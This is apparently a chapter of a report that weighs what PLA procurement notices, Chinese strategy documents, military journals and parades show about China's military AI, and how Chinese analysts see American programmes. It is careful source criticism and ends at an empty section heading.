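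The many requests for detecting ships and submarines are stronger evidence, since a single request might be one officer's experiment but repeated requests suggest a priority. Units wanted to track surface ships by combining data from different sensors, to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, and to help torpedoes home in on their targets. American submarines would be among the greatest dangers to a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan, but the requests don't show that the software can find a quiet submarine in a noisy sea. To train it, the PLA would need good recordings of American submarines, and it may not have many. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a Foreign Affairs article in which the same three researchers write that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as the electronic signatures of radars and weapons.

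Other maritime requests were for predictions of tides, fog and water temperature, which both a navy hunting submarines and a fishing fleet need. The researchers assumed a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA. That seems fair, but it means a study of military AI can include requests for weather forecasts.

### DeepSeek and other language models

Since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies began releasing strong language models, PLA units have requested them by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several examples. In August 2025 a unit requested a system that used DeepSeek to translate, summarise documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range,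 a closed network on which soldiers can practise, with DeepSeek providing "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, published on 20 November 2026, gave more examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records that the report cites. In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May a project called for four families of Chinese models to run on an internal network with no internet connection, to help write software and build AI agents. One buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

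The committees also cite a 10 July request for a cyber range that uses the same phrases about attack and penetration as the March 2025 request. The two notices may belong to the same project, so adding up the examples from both reports could count it twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

A request for a language model is better evidence of what the PLA could soon have than a request for a submarine detector. DeepSeek already exists, and its developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a unit with enough computers can download and run it. Because anyone can download the weights, the request does not show that DeepSeek the company is working with the PLA. Procurement records could also leave out a lot of use, because a unit that already has a server can try the model without buying anything.

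But the PLA may not find the models very useful. Cheung and Lau (2025) found that some powerful Chinese institutions backed DeepSeek while others remained sceptical. They wrote *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, which gave Reuters an early copy. In *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, Reuters said it was "not able to verify all the tenders" that Jamestown had seen. Reuters itself counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that named DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. It also reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, but could not establish whether all the products had been built, according to the version in the Taipei Times (2025).

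Other publications dropped these reservations when they picked up the story. Army Recognition's trade-press article *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* cites Reuters and reports that China is "standardizing on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA". A dozen tenders and some products that may not exist are weak evidence for "standardizing", which implies a system fielded in many units.

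In August 2026 Reuters reported its review of another kind of evidence, more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Research papers do not fit neatly on the ladder, because a researcher can describe a system that worked in the laboratory even if the PLA never asked for it.

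### What the records leave out

The most obvious gap in the records is secret purchases. In the 2020 collection, 16,294 of the 66,207 notices, or about a quarter, were marked confidential or secret, and those were only the secret purchases that left a visible trace. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the PLA's largest AI programs were probably classified or otherwise missing from their data. The absence of major weapons from the 2026 study is therefore poor evidence that the PLA isn't building any that use AI.

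Outsiders can't easily check the 2026 study either. The requests are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues did not give references to individual documents, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. It would have been better to publish at least the Chinese text of the requests they quote, but they may have had good reasons not to.

CSET used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to help sort the notices in both later studies and to translate the requests. Sorting is difficult when relevant notices are rare. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 notices concern AI, and that a model misclassifies 5% of the AI notices and 5% of the rest. It will correctly identify 1,900 AI notices but wrongly label 4,900 others as AI. CSET reduced this problem by combining the model with keyword searches, and in the study of awards a person decided cases where the two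 methods disagreed.

Translation can make a notice sound more warlike than it is. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a weapon's target or an object that a camera should detect. Probasco and colleagues point out this ambiguity in the requests about space, some of which were also too short to show whether the "algorithm" involved AI. They checked the original Chinese for the requests they analysed by hand, which were only part of the collection.

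Secrecy makes the PLA's effort look smaller than it is, and broad definitions make it look larger. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Deception seems less of a problem with procurement notices than it was with Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. The PLA writes the notices for Chinese suppliers, and thousands of false ones would waste the time of the companies it is trying to attract. The notices are therefore better evidence of what the PLA wants than a speech or a parade.

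### Alarm, doubt and policy

The same records can support alarm or doubt. The PLA is asking for AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and for deepfakes and other tools of psychological warfare. In 2023 and 2024, 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts in CSET's collection of awards. But the projects are small, and Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may have low expectations of each one. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, even though new companies can be a source of new ideas.

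Even a high failure rate would leave the PLA with a lot of AI. Suppose that half of the 9,000 requests led to an award, 80% of the awards to a delivery, half of the deliveries to a successful trial, and 30% of the successful trials to a fielded system. The PLA would then have 540 new fielded systems, most of them minor. If only 3% of the successful trials led to a fielded system, it would have 54. These rates are invented, and the real ones cannot be calculated from the public records. Dividing CSET's 2,857 awards by its 9,000 requests would not give the first rate, because the researchers did not match individual awards to requests.

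The PLA's interest in American chips also supports both readings. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. These requests show that the PLA is serious about AI but still wants American chips. It may not depend on them, since many other notices required Chinese technology.

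McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the United States should restrict China's access to American chips because PLA units want to buy them and also use models that Chinese companies trained on them. The second reason is stronger. It is hard to keep 16 chips from a determined army, because smugglers could carry them in a few suitcases. But a company that trains a leading model needs many thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

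In the February study, Probasco and colleagues also recommend that the Pentagon buy technology faster, partly because Chinese suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver. The Pentagon may well be too slow, but suppliers may miss the deadlines set in the requests. A small prototype should also take less time than a missile, so a fair comparison would be with the Pentagon's own small experiments.

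Their other proposals depend less on knowing exactly what the PLA has. One is for the United States to get better at hiding from Chinese sensors and deceiving them. Another is for it to talk to China about the risks of decision-support software. Talks require few resources, so they would be worthwhile even if only a few of these systems were ever used. McFaul and colleagues also warn against blanket bans on research with Chinese universities, because these could hurt American science.

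The House committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The procurement records do little to support this. The PLA wants Qwen for a command system, but that does not make the model dangerous to an American company that runs it on computers in the United States, as Airbnb does for customer support. The case for a ban depends on the committees' separate arguments about security flaws and reliance on Chinese suppliers.

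Probasco and colleagues also call for continued monitoring of the notices, partly to find signs that the PLA is already using some of these systems. Maintenance contracts, training courses for ordinary soldiers and repeat orders of the same product would be better signs of use than requests for more prototypes, because an army seldom pays to maintain software it has abandoned.

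## What can Chinese strategy documents and military writings prove?

A procurement notice can show that a PLA unit wants drone software, but not what kind of war the unit expects to fight. Chinese leaders and officers discuss that question in plans, white papers, textbooks, newspapers and journals. Their writings are good evidence of what China wants and what worries its experts, but they rarely show that a weapon works.

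### Which texts carry authority?

The table ranks the main kinds of text by authority, starting with the highest.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and State Council plans | The national leadership | Aims and priorities | Whether China will achieve them |
| Defence white papers | The government, writing largely for foreigners | Official policy | What leaders privately think of their forces |
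| PLA academy textbooks | The institutions that train officers | Doctrine | Whether units can carry it out |
| *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper | The military leadership, writing for soldiers | Problems that leaders want fixed | How the PLA compares with other armies |
| Journal articles | The individual author | Debate and technical obstacles | Official policy and secret progress |

Plans from the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, matter because officials have to act on them. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* notes that such a plan doesn't guarantee success, but that State Council papers usually prompt local governments and companies to act quickly. Textbooks and official dictionaries help outsiders interpret the plans. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang uses the PLA's dictionary of military terms to work out what "strategic management"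 means in the latest plan.

A journal article represents only its author's views. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang wrote that intelligentization will be "a new stage in the development of human civilization", but that does not make the claim PLA policy. Authors may also have a commercial interest in promoting military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a major supplier of AI to the PLA, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI.

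But a text's authority is a poor guide to how much its author knows about equipment. A sonar engineer may know far better than the State Council whether software can find a submarine.

### The AI plan of 2017

The targets that Eric Schmidt presented as a forecast come from the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Its revenue targets for the core AI industry were more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2030.

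The section on military-civilian integration is a single paragraph with no dates or numbers. In it, the government called for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a literal translation of a Chinese term for wargaming. It also wanted civilian researchers to join defence projects. Defence also appears in the 2030 goals, but only in a list of fields where China should use AI widely.

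China's 2017 AI plan said the country lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. So the plan shows that Chinese leaders wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and thought China was behind when they set that goal. It doesn't show that they expected to have the strongest AI-equipped armed forces by then.

### Intelligentized warfare

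Chinese strategists divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives an army vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with sensors, computers and networks, and intelligentization adds AI. The Chinese government said in its 2015 defence white paper that war was moving towards informatization. It added the third stage in July 2019, as Japan's NIDS (2022) points out, when the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* translates *zhinenghua*, the Chinese word for "intelligent" in that quotation, as "intelligentized".

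In the next paragraph of the white paper, the government admitted that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needed to improve its informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The goals were to mostly finish mechanization by 2020, basically complete military modernization by 2035 and have world-class forces by the middle of the century.

The first of these goals, mechanization, shows how hard it can be to check a claimed achievement. China declared it "basically accomplished" in late 2020, little more than a year after the white paper, according to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. The PLA may have replaced enough old equipment by then. But 2020 was also the deadline, and nobody had published criteria that could show the PLA had missed the goal.

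It is even harder to say exactly what intelligentized warfare is. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA has not released official guidance on the concept and keeps its definitions deliberately vague. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) had to reconstruct the concept from articles describing a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. Most writers expect AI to combine data from many sensors, suggest targets and shorten the time between seeing an enemy and striking. Some expect soldiers to gradually leave the battlefield.

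The concept is closely tied to what analysts call systems warfare. Chinese strategists think of an enemy force as a network of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons, and hope to win by breaking it. If an island had 30 mobile missile launchers, six radars and two command posts, an attacker could jam the radars, cut the data links and disable the command posts instead of hunting for every launcher. The launchers would still work, but their crews wouldn't know where to aim. NIDS describes Chinese discussions of using cyberattacks in this way to paralyse an enemy's chain of command. AI could help by identifying the few targets that matter most and attacking them faster than the enemy can repair them.

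The defender can make this harder by adding spare command posts and training crews to fight without orders. An army that relies on AI to connect everything also gives its enemy a similar target. Suppose a strike needs a sensor, a data link, analysis software, a command post and a missile, and each works 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chain works only 59% of the time. If jamming cuts the data link's reliability to 30%, the figure falls to 20%.

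The doctrine explains why PLA units ask for software that combines sensor data and advises commanders. It describes clearly how to paralyse an enemy, but it does not prove that the PLA can do so.

### The five-year plan for 2026–30

China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan in March 2026. Janes reports that the plan prioritizes the PLA's transition to intelligentized warfare. In the English translation published by the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them. It also wants the PLA to use its data better and adopt civilian technology more quickly.

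The plan commits China to some precise targets, such as a total forest stock of 22.4 billion cubic metres. Its two military chapters contain no comparable figure for drones, trained operators or anything else, so outsiders will not be able to use the chapters in 2030 to judge whether the PLA succeeded.

Tang finds much of the military material familiar. The new plan repeats the previous plan's instruction that the PLA speed up the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Tang takes repetition as a sign that earlier policies fell short. That is often a fair inference, but a government might also repeat an aim because the work is going well and will take 20 years. Tang's evidence on civilian companies is stronger. In 2019 the *PLA Daily* reported that efforts to bring them into military programs were slow or stalled in some regions, and in 2025 officials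 were still revising the procedures for certifying them.

Tang also warns against taking much comfort from this. The PLA improved a great deal over the past decade despite its inefficient administration, and the government has backed the new plan with detailed regulations and purges of senior officers. If these measures work, the PLA could progress faster than before.

### What the journal articles say about obstacles

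Bresnick's study for CSET is the most detailed account of what Chinese specialists think is slowing military AI. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for articles published from 2020 to 2022, read 130 about military AI, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

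Many of the problems concern data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are less intense than real battles. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy would try to deceive the sensors.

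Chinese authors also worried about the equipment that would connect an intelligentized force. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its ground station, and underwater drones can barely communicate over long distances. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones in quality. Several authors complained of missing technical standards, without which systems from different suppliers may not work together. Others pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

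Authors also had doubts about AI itself. They feared that commanders would not trust recommendations they couldn't understand, and that weapons might hit civilians or friendly troops. Some worried that a malfunction could start or escalate a war. At least one explicitly called for caution. In general, they still wanted China to develop military AI, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Most also thought the United States was ahead.

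These articles are useful because engineers and officers wrote them in Chinese for one another. They describe specific difficulties, such as the navy's filing habits, that an author trying to mislead foreigners would be unlikely to choose. An earlier CSET review of Chinese journals found some of the same problems, including a shortage of data. It also found too few staff with the right skills and security clearances, and too few advanced chips. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, quoted in Deseret News (2026), likewise found that limited access to advanced chips was still constraining the country's AI sector in 2024.

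Bresnick adds that the authors may not know about the PLA's most advanced work and could not publish it if they did. Censorship may also have removed some criticism. The method had other weaknesses that probably made the authors look more worried than Chinese specialists in general. The search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence" alongside "artificial intelligence", and people who write about strategic stability tend to write about dangers. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer can recommend a better network without thinking the present one is bad.

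The articles are also old by the standards of AI. Their objection that AI struggled with abstract concepts and reasoning was much stronger in 2022 than it is now. Better models do less to solve the other problems. A language model won't stop an enemy from jamming a drone's radio or supply the combat data the PLA lacks.

### The "Five Incapables"

The PLA also criticises its own officers, often in numbered slogans. The harshest, the "Five Incapables" from 2015, describes some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, Dennis Blasko (2019), a former American army attaché in Beijing, counted 557 appearances of five such slogans in the *PLA Daily* between 2006 and 2018, including 163 of the "Five Incapables".

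Blasko also describes a battalion with China's newest tank that lost a training exercise in 2018. Its commander explained that the unit had studied only what older tanks could do and did not completely understand the new ones. A satellite photograph would have shown the new tanks but not the unit's incomplete understanding of them.

Blasko rejects the objection that the criticism might be a trick to make the PLA look weak, because soldiers study these articles in compulsory political classes and China translates few of them. Such a trick would also teach the PLA's own soldiers to doubt their officers. The same evidence makes the white paper's 2019 admission more believable. The government may have wanted to reassure foreigners by writing that the PLA lagged far behind, but since 2013 it had been telling its own troops, in another slogan, that there were "big gaps" between the PLA and the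 world's advanced armed forces.

It is harder to know how weak the PLA is. Armies that criticise themselves may be improving faster than armies that don't, and the Pentagon, in a 2023 report quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), expected the PLA's list of shortcomings to "guide and accelerate" its modernization. American auditors also publish harsh reports about American weapons every year. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, concede that the PLA's criticisms of itself are subjective and suggest comparing them with what the PLA does and avoids doing.

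If the criticism of officers reflects distrust, China's leaders have a reason to buy software that advises those officers. But SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* argues that Xi Jinping's concentration of power conflicts with the PLA's doctrine of letting commanders decide how to carry out a mission. An officer who has to wait for permission gains little from a faster recommendation, and Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralized decisions may keep the PLA from using such software well.

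### Parades and drone films

On 3 September 2025 China held a large military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. The parade included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones on trucks, and four-legged robots. Chinese state media have reported that one soldier can supervise 200 drones.

A parade shows that an object exists and that leaders want people to see it. The object may be a working weapon, as the DF-17 missile in the 2019 parade apparently was. But seeing an underwater drone on a truck doesn't show how it navigates, whether it can distinguish a warship from a ferry, or how many the PLA will buy. After the Moscow air displays of 1955, American analysts misjudged how many of the aircraft the Soviet Union would buy.

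Better evidence would come from settings that China had not staged for display. For example, satellite photographs might show dozens of the same drone at ordinary bases, or Japan might track those drones on regular patrols.

The claim about 200 drones depends on what "supervise" means. Suppose each drone needs a human decision once every ten minutes, and each decision takes 15 seconds. Two hundred drones would need 20 decisions a minute, but one soldier could make only four. So either the drones decide most things for themselves, or the soldier approves actions for whole groups, or the drones follow a route programmed in advance, as far more than 200 do in commercial light shows.

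A film also leaves out the failures. If a demonstration works only 20% of the time, a team that tries it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one good film. To judge the swarm, analysts would need to know how many attempts there were, how many drones failed, and how often the soldier intervened. They would also need to know whether the drones could find targets that moved unexpectedly when the drones' radios and satellite navigation were jammed. The strongest evidence would be repeated success by an ordinary unit against opponents who chose their own tactics.

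### When the aims came true

Some Chinese plans have turned into very large programs. In the 2015 white paper, the government told the PLA to abandon the traditional belief that land outweighs sea, and said the navy would operate further from home. According to The Star's *Why China’s rapid military build-up is ‘hardly the whole story’* (2025), China launched its first home-built aircraft carrier in 2017 and a more advanced one, with electromagnetic catapults, in 2022. Its defence budget more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, from 887 billion yuan to 1.81 trillion.

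The white paper was a good guide to where the navy was going, partly because shipyard workers were already building the first of those carriers when the government published it. An aim deserves more weight when money or construction already supports it, and a carrier in a dry dock is easy to photograph. Technical writing can also give early warning, as Chinese papers on orbital weapons did before the 2021 test.

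Unlike Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, the Chinese plans mostly describe what China wants, not what it claims to have. Retelling can make them sound like boasts. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* says that the Chinese armed forces look "to dominate" by integrating AI. The Pentagon sentence it then quotes describes China's belief that the next revolution in warfare will come when armed forces fully adopt AI, a belief many American officers share.

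In the 2017 AI plan, the government called for civilian researchers and companies to help with military AI, and this aim also led to real activity. By 2023 and 2024, companies that reported no state ownership were winning hundreds of PLA contracts for such work. CSET reports that Cole McFaul, one of its researchers who studied those contracts, told the Wall Street Journal that "the sheer ambition" was surprising. Yet in the five-year plan of March 2026, the government was still promising to improve how civilian technology reaches the PLA.

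## How do Chinese analysts see American military AI?

Most of the Chinese officers and engineers who complain about the PLA's data and training think the United States is ahead, and many cite its lead as a reason for China to do more. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, which are mostly about catching up. Ninety of them mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. In the later part of that period, Americans were warning that China would overtake them or already had.

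### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

In November 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a plan, known as the Third Offset strategy, to preserve America's military advantage with new technology, including AI and uncrewed weapons. The first offset had relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on precision weapons and stealth.

Early Chinese reactions were mixed. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) describes several. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at Chinese air force colleges, thought Washington would struggle to pay for the strategy and to stop the technology from spreading. In 2015 Ye Jianjun, of a PLA academy for international relations, called the strategy "Cold War thinking". The next year three engineers at a Chinese missile company's research institute argued that American precision weapons depended on electronic warfare. They thought the Pentagon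 wanted more intelligent systems partly because Russian jamming in Ukraine had shown how vulnerable these weapons were.

Fan Gaoyue, a retired PLA senior colonel, sorted Chinese views of the US Third Offset strategy into three groups. Some analysts thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, some thought it was a hoax to hide American weakness, and others took it seriously. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, took it seriously and judged China to be 20 to 30 years behind in fields such as semiconductors. Fan expected China to invest in uncrewed systems, cyberspace and undersea warfare rather than match American programs one for one.

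In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University co-wrote an article about AlphaGo's military uses, which became the most cited of the 140. In another article that year, Hu argued that an army could catch up late in mechanization or informatization, but perhaps not in AI, "because war may not give you time". Hu advised against both haste and inaction.

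### Maven, Replicator and the war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system now combines data from many sources and can produce target lists, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

After American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in 2026, Chinese analysts quickly began studying how the Americans used AI. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, a *PLA Daily* commentary on 23 April said that AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations for the first time and urged the PLA to adopt it faster. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes a less enthusiastic view from Kuang Lasheng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Kuang attributed the speed of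 American targeting to years of spying and rehearsal before the war, which gave the software good data. Two of Kuang's colleagues, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, stressed the value of spare command posts and of attacks on the networks that connect an enemy's weapons.

These authors mostly found that the war confirmed what the PLA already believed. Their observations may still be right, but people who expect AI to transform war will easily find support for that in a war where one side used a lot of it. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) reports that some other Chinese analysts thought the war had exposed weaknesses in American military capabilities and alliances.

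Chinese reactions to the Replicator program were even more divided. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The Japan Times (2023) quotes her as saying they would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass". American commanders spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invading fleet. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman replied that people who wanted a hellscape should "prepare to burn in hell".

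Chinese specialists were more respectful. In *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study for the US Naval War College, Easton (2026) found that many thought large numbers of cheap drones would be important in future wars. They suggested that China develop shipborne lasers, improve its electronic warfare and attack American supply lines. Some suspected that Washington also wanted to make China spend money on countermeasures, much as earlier analysts had suspected a trap in the Third Offset. Easton thinks Chinese leaders found the idea of using drones this way unsettling but probably weren't convinced that the Americans had made it work.

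The Pentagon is also trying to link the sensors and weapons of all its services through Joint All-Domain Command and Control. PLA writers want similar networks for intelligentized warfare, with other routes for data if an enemy destroys part of the system. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* suggests the two efforts may end in parity.

### The mirror image

In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, returned from a visit to the Soviet Union and wrote that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) sees the same pattern today, with the United States and China each calling the other expansionist. Bronfenbrenner's mirror image is different from the mirror-imaging that misled American analysts about Soviet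 forces.

In military AI, each side tends to treat the other's plans as achievements and its own programs as late. Two Chinese authors writing in 2020 cited the Third Offset, a White House research plan, a roadmap for uncrewed systems up to 2034 and several new concepts of operations as examples of American progress. These were mostly documents, and they mistakenly attributed the White House plan to the US military. Eric Schmidt had similarly treated China's targets as achievements in 2017.

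Much of this comes from what each side can see. Officers know which of their own programs are late, which software crashes and which units refuse to use it, but they see the rival's speeches, plans and films of successful tests. Even an honest officer will probably overestimate the rival.

The two sides sometimes make opposite complaints about the same subject. Nicolas Chaillan blamed America's supposed defeat partly on Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, while in 2025 a PLA social media account attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI. Hicks wanted drones because China had the advantage in numbers, but in March 2026 writers in the *PLA Daily* were still trying to persuade the PLA to win by numbers. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley 2026) explains that these writers relied on Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square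 of its size, so 200 drones are worth four times as much as 100 equally good ones.

Each side also describes the other's warnings as a sign of fear. In July 2026 a former Pentagon official, Michael Sulmeyer, warned in Foreign Affairs that China would soon have an AI model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, replied that the article showed American anxiety. Wang pointed to the US military's use of AI in Iran and called Sulmeyer's accusations a case of a thief crying "stop thief". The interview appears in Suo (2026), *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* ("Former US defence official hypes 'China AI threat'").

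### The security dilemma and the spiral model

A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state may then arm, which leaves the first no safer. This can happen even when both governments understand each other perfectly, because a drone that can defend an island can usually attack one too.

The political scientist Robert Jervis added misperception to this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, each government knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning aggression, so it arms further. Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and restraint encourages it. The two models imply opposite policies, so a government needs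 to know which kind of rival it faces.

Some arithmetic shows how exaggeration can feed a spiral. Suppose that each of two countries wants 50 drones for its own purposes, plus half as many as it thinks the other has. If both count correctly, they will settle at 100 drones each. If each overestimates the other's force by a fraction *e*, they will settle at

*N* = 50 / (1 − 0.5(1 + *e*))

Each country ends up with 125 drones if both overestimate the other's force by 20%, and with 200 if they overestimate it by 50%. If each thinks the other has twice as many drones as it really has, the build-up never levels off. Real governments don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that modest exaggeration can enlarge both forces without causing a runaway race. Exaggeration also leads the rival to build more than it otherwise would, which makes the original warning look more accurate.

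The AI plans of 2014–18 are the clearest exchange of this kind. According to the Hoover Institution, American leaders began the Third Offset because China and Russia were becoming near-peer competitors, partly through better networks of sensors and command systems. Chinese strategists saw it as an attempt to widen the American lead. After the White House published its AI research plan in October 2016, many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington was making AI a national strategy. The Chinese government issued its own AI plan in July 2017, and some analysts thought it closely resembled the American one.

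That November, Schmidt cited the Chinese plan's targets when he warned of Chinese dominance. The preface to CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) cited the plan as evidence that other countries had noticed AI's importance. The following year Congress created the AI commission that Schmidt would chair, and the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The PLA had published little about its own AI strategy, as War on the Rocks observed, so the mostly civilian plan had to serve as evidence of Chinese military intentions.

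This sequence fits the spiral model, but it doesn't show that each plan caused the next. China had AI initiatives before 2016, and AlphaGo may have impressed its leaders more than any Pentagon strategy did. Congress might also have created the commission without a Chinese plan. Drafts or budgets that changed after a rival's announcement would be much better evidence.

The spiral model also leaves out real conflicts of interest. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow 2025) found that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan and might strike the Chinese mainland. If China wants to be able to take Taiwan and the United States wants to be able to stop it, the two will compete even if they understand each other's plans.

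Abbe warns that trying to imagine the other side's point of view can backfire when people already feel threatened, because they may imagine an enemy's plans and then treat them as real. She recommends looking for evidence that could prove an assumption wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out another danger besides mutual fear, which is that two countries might misjudge each other's AI and go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

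### Is the picture symmetrical?

The Chinese belief in an American lead may be accurate, and it agrees with the official American view. If the lead is real and Chinese authors describe it fairly, they aren't inflating a threat, even if they cite it to ask for money.

Some Chinese analysts' claims still went too far. One Chinese article from 2017 ranked China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI. Russia was gaining combat experience in Syria at the time, but its later performance in Ukraine makes its lead over China hard to believe.

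Chinese authors have interests to defend, as their American counterparts do, and some, like Wang Li, work for companies that sell AI to the PLA. Praising an American program may also be a way to criticise a Chinese one with less risk of censorship. Censorship also hides disagreement, so it is hard to know how many analysts privately think the American lead is exaggerated or that the PLA should slow down.

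Chinese statements to foreigners need to be read with extra care. Fan wrote in English for a University of California series with US Army funding, and the prediction that China would not compete program for program may have been meant to reassure Americans. The defence ministry's scorn for Replicator was probably meant to make China look unafraid. CSET notes that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

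Baptista reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) that Chinese researchers had used American models to help train military ones. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought Chinese models were better for the job, which suggests that their respect for American models is sincere. It is weaker evidence of how they see American weapons.

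Analysts in both countries can also be right that their own country is behind if they use different measures. Suppose one country has 1,000 drones that hit their targets 20% of the time, and the other has 300 that hit 60% of the time. Officers in the first country can truthfully say that they are behind in quality, and officers in the second that they are behind in numbers. But only one country can be behind in total hits, and here it is the second, which can expect 180 hits to the first's 200.

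Something similar may be happening with Replicator. Hicks was comparing numbers, while Chinese authors who admire American AI usually compare technology or combat experience. In 2023, Lau reported in *Is US replicating what China’s been doing for a decade* that analysts thought Replicator resembled what China had already been doing. Chinese and American officers may therefore each have been trying to acquire the other's strength.

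### Who in China urges caution?

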